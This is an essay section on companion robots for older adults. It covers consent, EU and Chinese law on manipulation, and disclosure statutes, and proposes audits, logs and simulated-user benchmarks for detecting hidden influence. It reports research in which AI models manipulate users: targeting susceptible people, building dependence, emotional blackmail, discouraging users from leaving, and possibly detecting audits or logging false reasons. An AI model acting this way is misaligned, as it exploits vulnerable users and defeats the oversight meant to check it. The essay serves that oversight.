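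Their argument also depends on a real threat to the person's later independence. That is plausible for Marie's ulcers, but much less so for another of their characters, 89-year-old Frank, whose daughter wants the robot to get him onto an online fishing forum. He isn't keen, and he would lose little freedom by refusing. Steering Ruth towards the maker's card evening in this way would be even harder to justify.

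Some restrictions mainly protect other people. Jenkins and Draper argue that carers' interests sometimes outweigh those of the older person, for instance if Louis's gambling could leave his family in debt. That may be a good reason to stop the poker, but stopping it would not protect Louis's autonomy. Some professional carers in the study suspected that children in such a case might be thinking of their inheritance.

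Dementia raises the question of whether a robot may deceive its user outright. In *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit*, a student essay from 2021, Dreiman imagines an 85-year-old man with dementia who asks when his mother is coming to visit. She died decades ago, and hearing this would distress him. Dreiman would have the robot change the subject if possible and deceive him only as a last resort. For a major decision such as surgery, Dreiman rules out deception, even if the truth might lead the person to refuse. Someone still has to judge how much the person understands, and the robot's user model would be a poor basis for that.

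### How constant help can weaken a person

Help can also reduce autonomy when nobody hides anything. Suppose the robot starts by reading out bus times for Ruth. Later it recommends a bus, and eventually it offers to book a taxi before she has thought about how to travel. She is glad of each offer. After a year, she has not planned any journeys herself and is no longer sure she could.

Andriella and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Ruth's skills could fade from lack of practice. She could lose confidence in her own judgment, or get used to leaving decisions to the robot. Her user model may make this worse if the software underestimates what she can do and offers help she doesn't need. The loss might become obvious only when the robot breaks or her daughter stops paying for it.

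None of the accounts of manipulation fits this harm well, because Ruth can see the help and has good reasons to accept each offer. Ordinary measures of success can also miss it, since a taxi that Ruth accepts in two seconds looks like excellent service, and an owner who makes fewer decisions may rate the robot more highly.

The evidence for this harm in homes is thin, and Andriella and colleagues rely largely on findings from other fields. In education, too much automated support can make learners passive, and people who hand control to an automated system can lose track of what is going on. Their example from elder care is a resident who refused to sleep without a Paro seal, which shows strong attachment but not a loss of skill. Van Maris and colleagues' four-week study of a Pepper robot also measured attachment, and it would have been too short to detect a gradual loss of ability.

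It is therefore plausible that constant help weakens some owners' skills, but nobody has shown how often this happens or how serious it is. Illness and age can also take away skills, so if Ruth got worse at planning a journey, that alone would be little evidence that the robot was the cause. Some help probably preserves skills. A reminder that gets Ruth to the bus stop may keep her travelling alone for longer. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without robots over several years, and test what the owners can do with the robot switched off.

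Andriella and colleagues distinguish between help that supports a person's ability to act and help that replaces their judgment. A robot could ask Ruth which bus she plans to take and step in only if she has misread the timetable. This would take longer than booking a taxi, and she might find it irritating on a wet morning. On some days she may reasonably prefer the taxi.

### What the law forbids

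If Ruth lived in the European Union, the AI Act would protect her against some forms of manipulation. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, contains two relevant bans. One is on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The system uses such a technique.
2. The objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
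3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban is on exploiting vulnerabilities that result from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only if the exploitation materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the technique doesn't have to be hidden or deceptive. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

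Article 5 of the Act bans manipulation only when it leads to significant harm. The secret exercise would almost certainly be legal, because a walk that Ruth's doctor recommends is unlikely to harm her, though it might not be if the robot sent her out on icy pavements. Susser and colleagues would object to the secrecy even if the walk did her good.

The open guilt trip would probably be legal too. A regulator could argue that the robot exploits a vulnerability due to Ruth's age, but being 79 does not by itself make someone prone to guilt, and grief and loneliness are not among the vulnerabilities the Act lists. One reluctant walk is also not a significant harm. Months of guilt that damaged her mental health might be, since the Act's introductory text includes harm that builds up over time.

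The hidden commission could well count as a deceptive technique, but an unsuitable pair of shoes would hardly count as significant harm. If the robot used the same method to steer Ruth's savings into a bad investment, the ban would be much more likely to apply. She would have to rely on ordinary consumer law for the shoes. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if doing so is likely to change what the average consumer buys, even if the harm is not significant.

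In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published broader draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The rules would forbid providers from using misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from making psychological control, dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Any binding version may differ.

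Under the draft, the secret push to exercise would again be hard to challenge, because going for a walk is a reasonable decision. A guilt trip could count as emotional manipulation if it damaged Ruth's dignity or mental health. The hidden commission could break the rule on misleading information if it led her to buy shoes that made no sense for her, even if she lost little money.

Two Chinese industry groups have also called for limits. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that they issued an initiative on companion humanoids in July, days after UBTech unveiled its lifelike U1 robots. UBTech says the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, which is far better than the results of the independent tests described earlier. An industry initiative can influence how companies design such robots, but it does not protect owners as a legal ban would.

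Neither the EU's bans nor the Chinese draft fully covers the slow loss of skill and confidence. Article 5 requires material distortion of behaviour, which is hard to show from a year of taxi rides that Ruth was glad to take. The Chinese draft comes closer because it forbids designing for dependence, but a maker could reply that it only wanted to save her the trouble of reading a timetable.

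## Who can consent, and to what

A robot that secretly times its suggestions to get Ruth walking would be much easier to defend if she had asked it to. But her agreement would mean little if she didn't know what the software does, couldn't follow the explanation, said yes only to please her daughter, or had no practical way to stop it later. Valid consent therefore requires information, understanding, capacity, voluntariness and the ability to withdraw, and a companion robot makes each of these hard to secure.

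### The conditions one by one

Ruth needs to know whatever might change her decision, such as what the software infers about her, how it uses this to choose what to say and when, and who profits. A maker could fit all this on one page. If the software keeps learning, the maker can't know in advance what it will have discovered about her by next spring, but can still tell her what the software is rewarded for and which methods it may try.

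Ruth also has to understand the information. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. Ruth could likewise agree to "personalised support" without realising that it involves keeping a record of her lonely evenings. A robot's appearance can also contradict its maker's explanation. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work Berzuk and colleagues discuss, calls it a betrayal if a robot turns its painted eyes away but keeps watching through a hidden camera on the side of its head. Even if Ruth had read about the camera, she might still feel unobserved when the robot looked away.

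Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, it depends on whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Someone may be able to decide whether she wants a robot in her living room but unable to weigh what years of mood records could reveal about her.

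A choice can be voluntary even when there are few alternatives, as when a patient freely accepts the only drug that works. But a company can make it needlessly hard to refuse. Berzuk and colleagues point to "take it or leave it" contracts, which customers must accept whole or not at all. If a maker offers fall alerts only to owners who also accept mood profiling, Ruth's signature is little evidence that she wants the profiling.

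Finally, she must be able to change her mind. This is easy in the first week and may be much harder after a year.

### Why knowledge may not protect people

Even a well-informed owner may not be in control of how she responds to a robot. The argument of Berzuk and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. A social robot shows signs of life, such as a smile or an attentive gaze, without the inner states that accompany them in a person.
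2. These signs trigger responses that are probably rooted in biology. Infants follow a robot's gaze, and adults attribute feelings to abstract shapes that move around.
3. Knowing that the robot is a machine does not switch these responses off, just as viewers become attached to film characters they know to be invented.
4. A robot can use the responses to affect people's decisions, including the decision to go on using it.
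5. A fully informed person may therefore still be unable to make a meaningful choice.

The argument requires only that people are not aware "on all conscious and unconscious levels" that they are dealing with a machine. They need not mistake the robot for a living thing.

In one experiment the paper describes, participants did a tedious task and knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because they thought the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. In another experiment, a robot that matched its script to people's cultural background got them to help it for nearly 30% longer.

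These encounters were short, and more than half of the people in the first experiment did stop. Berzuk and colleagues also rely on older studies in which physical robots affected people more strongly than on-screen characters did, but Esterwood and colleagues did not find this difference in their later analysis. The argument is weakest in its last step, which concludes that people are unable to choose because they are unable to avoid a feeling.

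### Influences that people choose to feel

People often agree to influences that they understand and still feel. People who go to a horror film want to be frightened, and they are, even though they know that nobody is in danger. Someone who orders a second glass of wine knows it will make her more talkative. Feeling an influence therefore doesn't rule out consenting to it. It seems enough that people can roughly foresee the effect and limit it.

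Ruth may similarly expect to grow fond of a robot, and want to. She can also decide before it arrives, when its voice and gaze cannot yet influence her. This is a good answer to the claim that informed people cannot meaningfully choose a social robot.

The comparison with film is less reassuring about what happens afterwards, because a film ends after two hours and nobody asks viewers to sign a contract while the film is affecting their emotions. Alcohol is a closer comparison because it affects the judgment people need for their next decision, and the law on alcohol does not rely on consent alone. Berzuk and colleagues, who write mainly from a Canadian perspective, note that businesses serving alcohol have a legal duty to take steps to keep their customers safe. They think companies that profit from lowering people's guard with a sociable robot should be accountable in a similar way.

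Consent is also limited in scope. A boxer agrees to be punched under certain rules, but not to be stabbed. Likewise, Ruth's agreement to live with a robot she will become fond of does not allow its maker to use that fondness to sell her shoes.

### Agreeing to influence one will not notice

Suppose brisk music works best when Ruth doesn't realise it is meant to get her walking. The effect may disappear if the robot tells her the music's purpose each time, but if it doesn't tell her, she seems to be consenting to something she is unaware of.

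The puzzle largely goes away if Ruth agrees in advance to a kind of influence without knowing when it will happen. Patients in blinded drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Ruth could tell the robot, "Use music to get me out after lunch, and don't tell me when you're doing it."

But trial patients have protections that Ruth may lack. An ethics committee has approved the trial, someone keeps a record of who received what, and the trial ends on a set date. If Ruth's robot went further than she had allowed, for instance by playing songs from her husband's funeral, she might not realise it had chosen them deliberately. She cannot object to something she doesn't notice, so her advance consent protects her only to the extent that she, or someone she trusts, can later check a record of what the robot did.

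Secrecy may also be less necessary than it seems. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. A maker who claims that influence must be hidden to work should have to show this before asking Ruth to accept it.

### Consent to an act, a class of acts or a goal

Ruth's consent can be narrow or broad, and each version leaves something open.

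| What Ruth agrees to | Example | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One act | "Yes, tell my daughter that I slept badly." | Whether she really considered it, or had tired of being asked |
| A class of acts | "You may choose music and pick times for walks." | What happens when several permitted acts combine |
| A goal | "Help me walk more." | Which methods the robot may use, and how hard it may push |

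Asking her about each act gives her the most control in principle, but with 30 to 45 contacts a day, she would soon say yes without listening, and the robot could affect her answer by choosing when and how to ask. Consent to a class of acts is less tiring, but it would have allowed all four steps of the Thursday evening that kept her from the library. Consent to a goal, such as walking more, is broader still, because it could cover making her feel guilty about her late husband if that might help her walk more.

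A reasonable agreement could combine the three. Ruth would name a goal, the methods she accepts and those she rules out, and an end date. The robot would still ask separately before doing anything especially sensitive, such as passing on information about her.

Some evidence suggests that people want such a combination. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, showed 200 people four short videos in which a robot, shown as an animated figure on a screen, assisted a human coach. The client had already given the robot access to an activity tracker. In front of the coach, the robot reported signs of exercise and suggested that a raised heart rate on "date night" might mean intimate activity. In two of the videos, it had first asked the client which information it could share.

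Participants imagined being the client and rated, on a seven-point scale, how appropriately the robot treated their privacy. The videos in which it asked permission averaged 4.17 and 4.75, and those in which it did not averaged 2.77 and 2.94. Participants evidently did not consider general access to the tracker enough. When asked about timing, 100 people wanted the robot to request permission both before and during the session, 99 only before it, and one only during it.

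The study found no significant effect of how fully the robot explained its data (transparency) or whether it spoke without being asked (proactivity). This is weak evidence that they don't matter, because the two features always changed together between otherwise matching videos and the researchers could not separate their effects.

The client in the videos also approved every request, so asking permission raised the ratings without keeping anything private. A maker could exploit this by adding permission requests that almost nobody refuses.

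### Withdrawing after a year together

The right to stop using a companion robot protects people less if stopping is painful. In 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed the chatbot's ability to hold erotic conversations. Berzuk and colleagues report that users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention. The company eventually restored the feature for people whose "relationship" with their chatbot had begun before the change. Those users had not chosen to stop, and choosing to stop may hurt less. But someone who expects such a loss may keep a robot she no longer trusts.

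Dependence can be a problem even without attachment. After a year, Ruth's robot may remind her to take her pills, place her calls and alert her daughter if she falls. If she can end the mood profiling only by unplugging the robot, ending it means losing all these services at once. To withdraw freely, she would need either the option to refuse one use of her data and keep the services, or time to arrange replacements.

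The robot may also influence Ruth's decision to withdraw consent. De Freitas and colleagues found that several companion apps tried to stop users from leaving when they said goodbye, and a robot could make a sad noise when Ruth asks it to stop tracking her mood. A switch that turns off tracking without a conversation would avoid this. In the EU, the GDPR already requires that withdrawing consent to the use of personal data be as easy as giving it. Ruth's profile can be deleted, but it is harder to remove what the software has learned from her and now applies to other owners.

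Continued use doesn't prove continued consent either. Carroll and colleagues' work suggests that a robot might change what Ruth approves of, so her "yes" after a year could partly result from the robot's influence. She might answer more independently if asked again after a week without it. But a week alone is a lot to ask of a lonely person, and if she missed the robot, that might only mean it was good company.

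### People with dementia or mild cognitive impairment

Mild cognitive impairment is a decline in thinking or memory beyond what is normal for a person's age. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, reports that nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have it. Many of them can still make their own decisions, so a relative's consent cannot replace theirs. In a pilot study by Respess and colleagues, 11 older adults and nine family care partners met a Pepper robot designed for people with this condition. Nearly all thought such robots could help with loneliness, but many worried about patronising language. A few short explanations on different days might respect a person with mild cognitive impairment more than a long form, and would also show whether they remember what they agreed to.

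As dementia progresses, a person may come to believe that the robot is human. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked 825 American adults to imagine having dementia and to say how they would feel if their main support person let them believe that an artificial companion was human. Of those who answered, 69.3% said they would be uncomfortable, most of them very uncomfortable. Among people aged 65 and over, the figure was 73%.

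The question was about deception by omission, so the 69.3% do not necessarily object to companion robots. The survey took place in June 2020, before today's conversational robots, and the participants were mostly white and well educated. None had dementia, but about a quarter reported memory problems, and they felt much the same as the rest. Some participants wrote that they could not predict how they would feel, and 16 expected to have no opinion or not care.

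Since nearly a third would be comfortable with the deception, a family can't safely assume either answer. Ruth could record her wishes now, while she can still weigh the question. Philosophers disagree about how much advance instructions should count. Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier, competent wishes should take priority because they express her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser replied that following those wishes can neglect the interests of the person as she is now.

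Suppose Ruth writes at 79 that no machine should ever deceive her. At 86, she mistakes the robot for a nurse and brightens every time it wishes her good morning. Dworkin's view would favour correcting her or removing the robot, while Dresser's would give more weight to her present pleasure. The opposite case is easier. If she once agreed to the robot but now covers it with a towel or turns it to the wall, her family should treat that as a refusal, because she can still show that she dislikes something even if she can no longer give valid consent.

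### Children

A parent can give legal permission for a child, but that doesn't mean the child understands the robot. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with the small robot Nao. He showed fewer behaviours associated with autism than in class, and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. The researchers saw this as promising, but warned of "permanent attachment" and a preference for robots over people. A single session with one child cannot show whether the benefit lasts. Because such a robot is meant to change the child's behaviour, his parents need to know which changes it is meant to produce and how.

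Children also tell robots secrets that they would not tell an adult. A parent who consents to the recordings may later read them, so parental consent does not protect a child's privacy from the parents. An eight-year-old can probably understand "it remembers what you say, and Mum can read it", and could then decide what to tell the robot. The child should be able to refuse to talk to it, even if the parents have agreed. Permission should also expire, because a 15-year-old may not want a company to keep a description of her character that it began when she was six.

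### Relatives who buy the robot

Ruth's daughter chose the robot and accepted the maker's terms, but she can't consent for Ruth, who is able to decide for herself. Ruth might agree because refusing a present seems ungrateful, or because her daughter has mentioned care homes. Her daughter also has her own reason to want the robot, since its reports would ease her worries.

It would help if someone else asked Ruth for her consent while her daughter was out of the room, and if the robot came on trial, so that returning it was a normal outcome. She would also need to know who the robot works for. When Nilgar and colleagues asked whose robot was in their videos, only six of the 200 participants thought it belonged to the client alone, and most chose the coach or a third party. People may regard a robot that reports on them as somebody else's, even when it is in their own home.

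### Bystanders

Ruth's carer did not choose the robot, has no account with its maker and cannot see what it has stored about her. She could avoid its microphones only by refusing to work there, so she does not consent just by continuing to come. A visitor can leave more easily, but won't know there is a reason to unless someone has mentioned the recording.

Ruth can't consent for either of them, and she can't realistically collect a signature from everyone who comes to the door. A maker could reduce the problem by deleting the speech of anyone who hasn't agreed, but the software would first have to analyse each voice to identify the speaker. A switch that turns off the microphones during visits is cruder but avoids that analysis, although Ruth would have to remember to use it.

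### What the law requires people to be told

Several new laws require companies to disclose that a system is AI or that it reads emotions. Legislators mostly had chatbots in mind, but the definitions are often broad enough to cover robots.

| Law | Who must learn what | Does it cover physical robots? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2026 | People who interact with an AI system: that it is AI, unless this is obvious | Yes |
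| EU AI Act, Article 50(3), since August 2026 | Everyone exposed to emotion recognition: that it is in use | Yes, but private owners have no duty to tell anyone |
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Users who could reasonably mistake the system for a human, and all known minors: that it is AI | Probably, if the robot converses and sustains a relationship |
| New York's AI companion law, since November 2025 | All users: that they are not communicating with a human | Probably, if the robot has three listed features |

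The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explicitly cover humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets. A maker cannot rely on the exception for robots that are obviously AI if its robot is aimed at people who may find this less obvious, such as children or older people. Very lifelike robotic pets do not count as obviously AI either. One prominent notice is often enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be needed for vulnerable people and for companions that invite attachment. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough.

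The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. It doesn't mention a screen. It excludes stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses. The law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that the law applies to any system that can serve social or emotional needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may disagree about what counts as "sustained".

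ElliQ would probably qualify, but Paro would not because it doesn't talk. The basic notice would rarely apply to ElliQ, since it looks like a lamp and few people would mistake it for a human. Known minors must always be told, and during long conversations they must be reminded at least every three hours and advised to take a break.

New York's law requires the notice even if no one could be misled. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) describes an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ seems to fit, but a robot that never asked unprompted questions about emotions would not. The notice is due at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. A robot that talks to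 its owner in short bursts could therefore comply with one sentence each morning.

From January 2027, New York will prohibit a dozen features in companion chatbots that interact with under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency (Xinhua, 2026, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*). The ban would apply to a talking toy only if the toy counts as a companion chatbot. California also passed a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

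Most of these notices would tell Ruth that her robot is a machine, which she already knows, but not that its software has classed her as lonely or why the robot speaks to her on Sunday evenings. The EU's rule on emotion recognition comes closest, but it applies only to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It would seem not to cover software that judged her mood only from the content of her words, even though words have been a better guide than faces or tone of voice in some tests.

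The AI Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to announce it, but exempts people who use it privately. A care home with such a robot would have to inform residents, staff and visitors. In Ruth's own flat, neither she nor her daughter would have to tell the carer under this rule, although data protection law may require the maker to do so.

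## How hidden influence could be detected and limited

A notice telling Ruth that her robot is a machine does not help her find out whether it affects what she does. She would have to compare how she behaves on the same day with and without its suggestions, but she can observe only one of the two.

### Why one person can hardly detect it

Suppose Ruth buys something online on 20% of days when the robot makes no suggestions and on 30% of days when it does. That is a large effect, since it means half as many purchases again. To detect it, she could have someone toss a coin each morning to decide whether the robot may make suggestions, and then count the days with a purchase in each condition. The number of days she needs in each condition is

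n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2, p₂ is 0.3, and p̄ is their average, 0.25. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the robot has no effect. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

- The first term is 1.96 × √0.375, or 1.200.
- The second term is 0.842 × √0.37, or 0.512.
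- Their sum squared, divided by 0.01, is about 293.

Ruth would need 293 days in each condition, or more than 19 months in all. This estimate is optimistic because the formula treats days as independent. A suggestion she hears on Monday may lead to a purchase on Tuesday, when the robot is silent, which would shrink the measured difference between the two conditions. The maker might also update the software several times before she finished.

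Asking the user for her impressions can't replace the test. When Sabour and colleagues had chatbots steer people's emotional decisions, 86% of those who used the simpler manipulative version found it helpful, compared with 87% of those who used the honest one.

Knowing about a method doesn't make it easy to spot either. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and argue with a chatbot in four conversations. In two of these, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across the experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

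Halfway through the experiment, the researchers told participants about the sensing. One participant said that even then, "during the chat, I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The experiment does not show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. When the chatbot had the signals and the extra instructions, it also asked fewer questions, which may have made it sound more certain.

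### What an auditor would need

An auditor with access to a thousand homes could let the robots make suggestions in 500 of them, chosen at random, and not in the others. After one day, the auditor would have 500 observations in each condition, more than the 293 that Ruth needs.

The auditor would have to be able to withhold the robot's suggestions, since records alone can't show what owners would have done without the suggestions. The auditor would also need a yes or no on whether each owner bought anything that day, but nobody would have to read the owners' conversations.

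Third, the auditor needs some access to the user models, because an average can hide an effect on a few people. In the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who were susceptible. Suppose a robot's suggestions raise the share of days with a purchase from 20% to 30%, but only among the 2% of owners it has classed as lonely. The share across all owners then rises to just 20.2%. Detecting this would take about 630,000 observations in each condition, or three and a half years of data from a thousand homes. If the auditor could test the 20 lonely owners in those homes separately, a month of data would be enough.

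Finally, the robot's software must not be able to detect an audit, or it could behave differently during one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) solved a similar problem in their disclosure experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by never sending participants' group assignments to the chatbot's server. An auditor could block suggestions after the software has chosen them, but software that learns from results might still detect that some had no effect.

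Makers have little reason to give auditors access voluntarily. According to Berlinger and colleagues, products sold directly to consumers are unlikely to face institutional review, whereas the public agencies that hosted ElliQ pilots reviewed the robot first. Agencies that pay for robots could make this access a condition of the contract.

### Publishing the objective

A test of this kind measures influence but doesn't distinguish a welcome reminder from a sales trick. Publishing the robot's objective would help. If the maker of Ruth's robot disclosed that one approval counts as much as 50 minutes of use, anyone could work out that the robot favours the long chat over the call to her daughter. A complete disclosure would also reveal a commission on walking shoes.

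Reading the robot's objective would not reveal which methods the software discovers, and these depend partly on the language model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave two models additional goals, such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. With these goals, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for building dependence rose by 0.70 points on a ten-point scale, and its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36 points. The simulated user also became less able to resist the model. When GPT-5.4 had the same kind of goals, the user's resistance was almost unchanged. An auditor would therefore have to test the robot as well as read its objective, and test it again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

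A company could also publish one objective and use another, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Logs of suggestions and plans

A useful log would record each suggestion, the data behind it, the alternatives and the predicted result of each option. For the card evening, the log might show that the software estimated a 20% chance of a yes on Wednesday and a 60% chance on Sunday after the daughter's call, so it waited until Sunday. A transcript would not show this, because the invitation would be worded the same way on either day.

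The best evidence for recording reasons comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that warns people about manipulation during a chat. They first tried to detect manipulative tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). The researchers then had the manipulative chatbot choose a tactic and a hidden aim before it wrote each reply. Warnings based on these plans greatly reduced the chatbot's influence.

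The chatbot in this experiment recorded its plans because the researchers told it to. A company with something to hide could leave it out of the record, and a language model can write down a plausible reason that had no part in its choice. Software that has learned from rewards may have no reason to record except that one action scored higher than another. Logging facts that need no interpretation is safer. Wei and colleagues propose recording which bodily signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active, though they did not test such a log.

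When a plan uses several devices, the log would have to link the steps. If every command on the Thursday Ruth missed the card club had included its plan's number, an auditor could have put the four steps in order and compared them with the plan's goal.

This would also make an experiment much shorter. In that example, one step raised the chance that Ruth stayed in from 40% to 50%, and all four together raised it to 77%. By the same formula, testing a single step would take about 387 Thursdays in each condition, or 15 years in all. Testing all four together would take about 27 in each condition, or roughly a year with Ruth alone, and much less time if an auditor could test many homes at once.

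A joint log would miss a combination that nobody planned, such as when each device learns its own step separately. Researchers could measure how well auditors can use such logs by hiding known plans among ordinary household commands and counting how many the auditors find.

### Tests with simulated users

An auditor can also test a robot's software before anyone takes the robot home, by running thousands of conversations in which a language model plays the owner. Two simulated owners could be identical except that the robot's user model of one contains the entry "lonely". If the robot tells only that owner about a card evening, the auditor has found selective treatment that neither of two real owners could see from their own conversations.

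Several benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, measure related behaviour in chatbots. *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), has 660 prompts that test for six kinds of behaviour, including flattery, favouring certain brands and trying to keep people using the chatbot. *INTIMA*, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), has 368 prompts about companionship. All the models it tested, which came from four families, encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. This result is a useful warning for someone building a homework helper, but it is harder to interpret for a companion robot, which people buy for company.

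Longer conversations allow subtler tactics. Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies. Four models averaged more than 30 of the possible 150 points. The models used flattery and hidden tactical moves, which a simple safety filter could easily miss, but never flatly denied facts.

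These scores do not show whether real people would give in. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about policy, money and health. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it only had a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally.

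In the real conversations, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, but among Yue and colleagues' simulated users, emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly linked to giving in. Guilt may still work on real people, since the model may have used it mainly on those who were already resisting. But the difference between the two results is a good reason not to judge a robot's influence by how often it appeals to guilt.

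Simulated users also behave differently from people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they asked about twice as many questions as real people, and 39% of their messages contained polite expressions such as "please" or an apology, compared with 20% of real people's. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has simulated users write short messages with typing errors and reveal things gradually, to make them more realistic.

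Even with a more realistic simulated user, a benchmark of written chats would miss much of how a robot can influence someone, such as by making a sad noise or dimming a lamp. Some benchmarks, such as the 100 prompts in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025), also test only one reply at a time. They could show that a robot discourages Ruth from calling her daughter tonight, but not that over a year it has made her less inclined to call.

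### Limiting what the robot remembers and infers

A maker could instead restrict some of the information that makes influence effective. A rule might forbid the software to infer that a user is lonely, or allow it to use data on poor sleep to send a health alert but not to time an invitation.

Before their main experiment, Wei and colleagues ran a small test that suggests where such a rule should apply. Four researchers judged whether the chatbot's replies were adapting to the person's emotions. They detected this in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the bodily signals and the instruction to use them, but in only 7 of 252 when it had the signals alone. So removing the instruction may be enough for a language model that doesn't learn from its results. Software that does learn could learn to use the signals without an instruction, so its maker would have to remove the signals too.

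Such limits are easy to get around, even by accident. If the software is not allowed to store the label "lonely", it can still learn that Ruth says yes on Sunday evenings after she has given short answers in the morning. An auditor would have to check whether the robot still treats lonely owners differently without the label.

Editable memory gives Ruth some control. She could open her profile and replace "lonely" with "needs a new hearing aid", correcting the early, self-reinforcing mistake. But she might not recognise "responds best after 7 p.m." as something to worry about, and few people want to check a year of notes.

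Deletion also has to last, because the software may draw the same conclusion again if the old conversations remain in storage. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) describes a way to test for this kind of problem. It simulates weeks to months of conversations in which facts about a user change or stop being true, and records the whole memory before and after each session. An auditor could delete an entry in such a simulation and check whether it returns. The test would have to examine the robot's behaviour as well as its notes.

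### Physical switches

A switch that cuts the power to a microphone works even if an intruder has taken over the software, unlike a mute button that relies on the software to turn the microphone off. An engineer can check which kind a robot model has by opening one and tracing the circuit.

A switch can stop new recordings, but it doesn't affect old ones or how the robot uses them. Covering the camera leaves the microphone and any radar running. If Ruth turns off the microphone, the robot can no longer hear her call for help after a fall, so a separate switch for each sensor would be more useful than one for all of them.

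Wei and colleagues want people to be able to turn off the use of bodily signals at any point in a conversation without losing the rest of the service. The chatbot would then receive neither the signals nor the instructions to act on them. Half of their experiment used a chatbot without either, and it was less persuasive. They did not test whether people would find or use such a switch.

### How ElliQ's maker limits engagement

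Intuition Robotics has tried to limit its own robot, ElliQ. In August 2026, Berlinger and colleagues published an analysis of three documents: the company's code of ethics, a commentary by its chief executive, Dor Skuler, and an unpublished guide to ElliQ's character. Two of the seven authors, including Skuler, work for the company and had helped to write the documents. Berlinger and colleagues disclose this, but their paper is still partly the company's account of its own good intentions.

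The company's founder drafted the first principles in 2016, before there was a product. In the current code, the company justifies the daily limit on ElliQ's overtures by the risk of over-reliance, and says the robot will also create opportunities for contact with other people. Berlinger and colleagues interpret this as rejecting any measure of success that puts time with an AI ahead of time with people. The team also discussed whether a relative who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided that the user should keep control.

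These are sensible answers to problems that other makers may not have considered. But the study analyses documents and has no data on use, so it can't show whether limiting ElliQ's overtures makes owners rely on it less. The limit also doesn't restrict how long each conversation lasts, so ten overtures a day could still lead to ten 40-minute chats.

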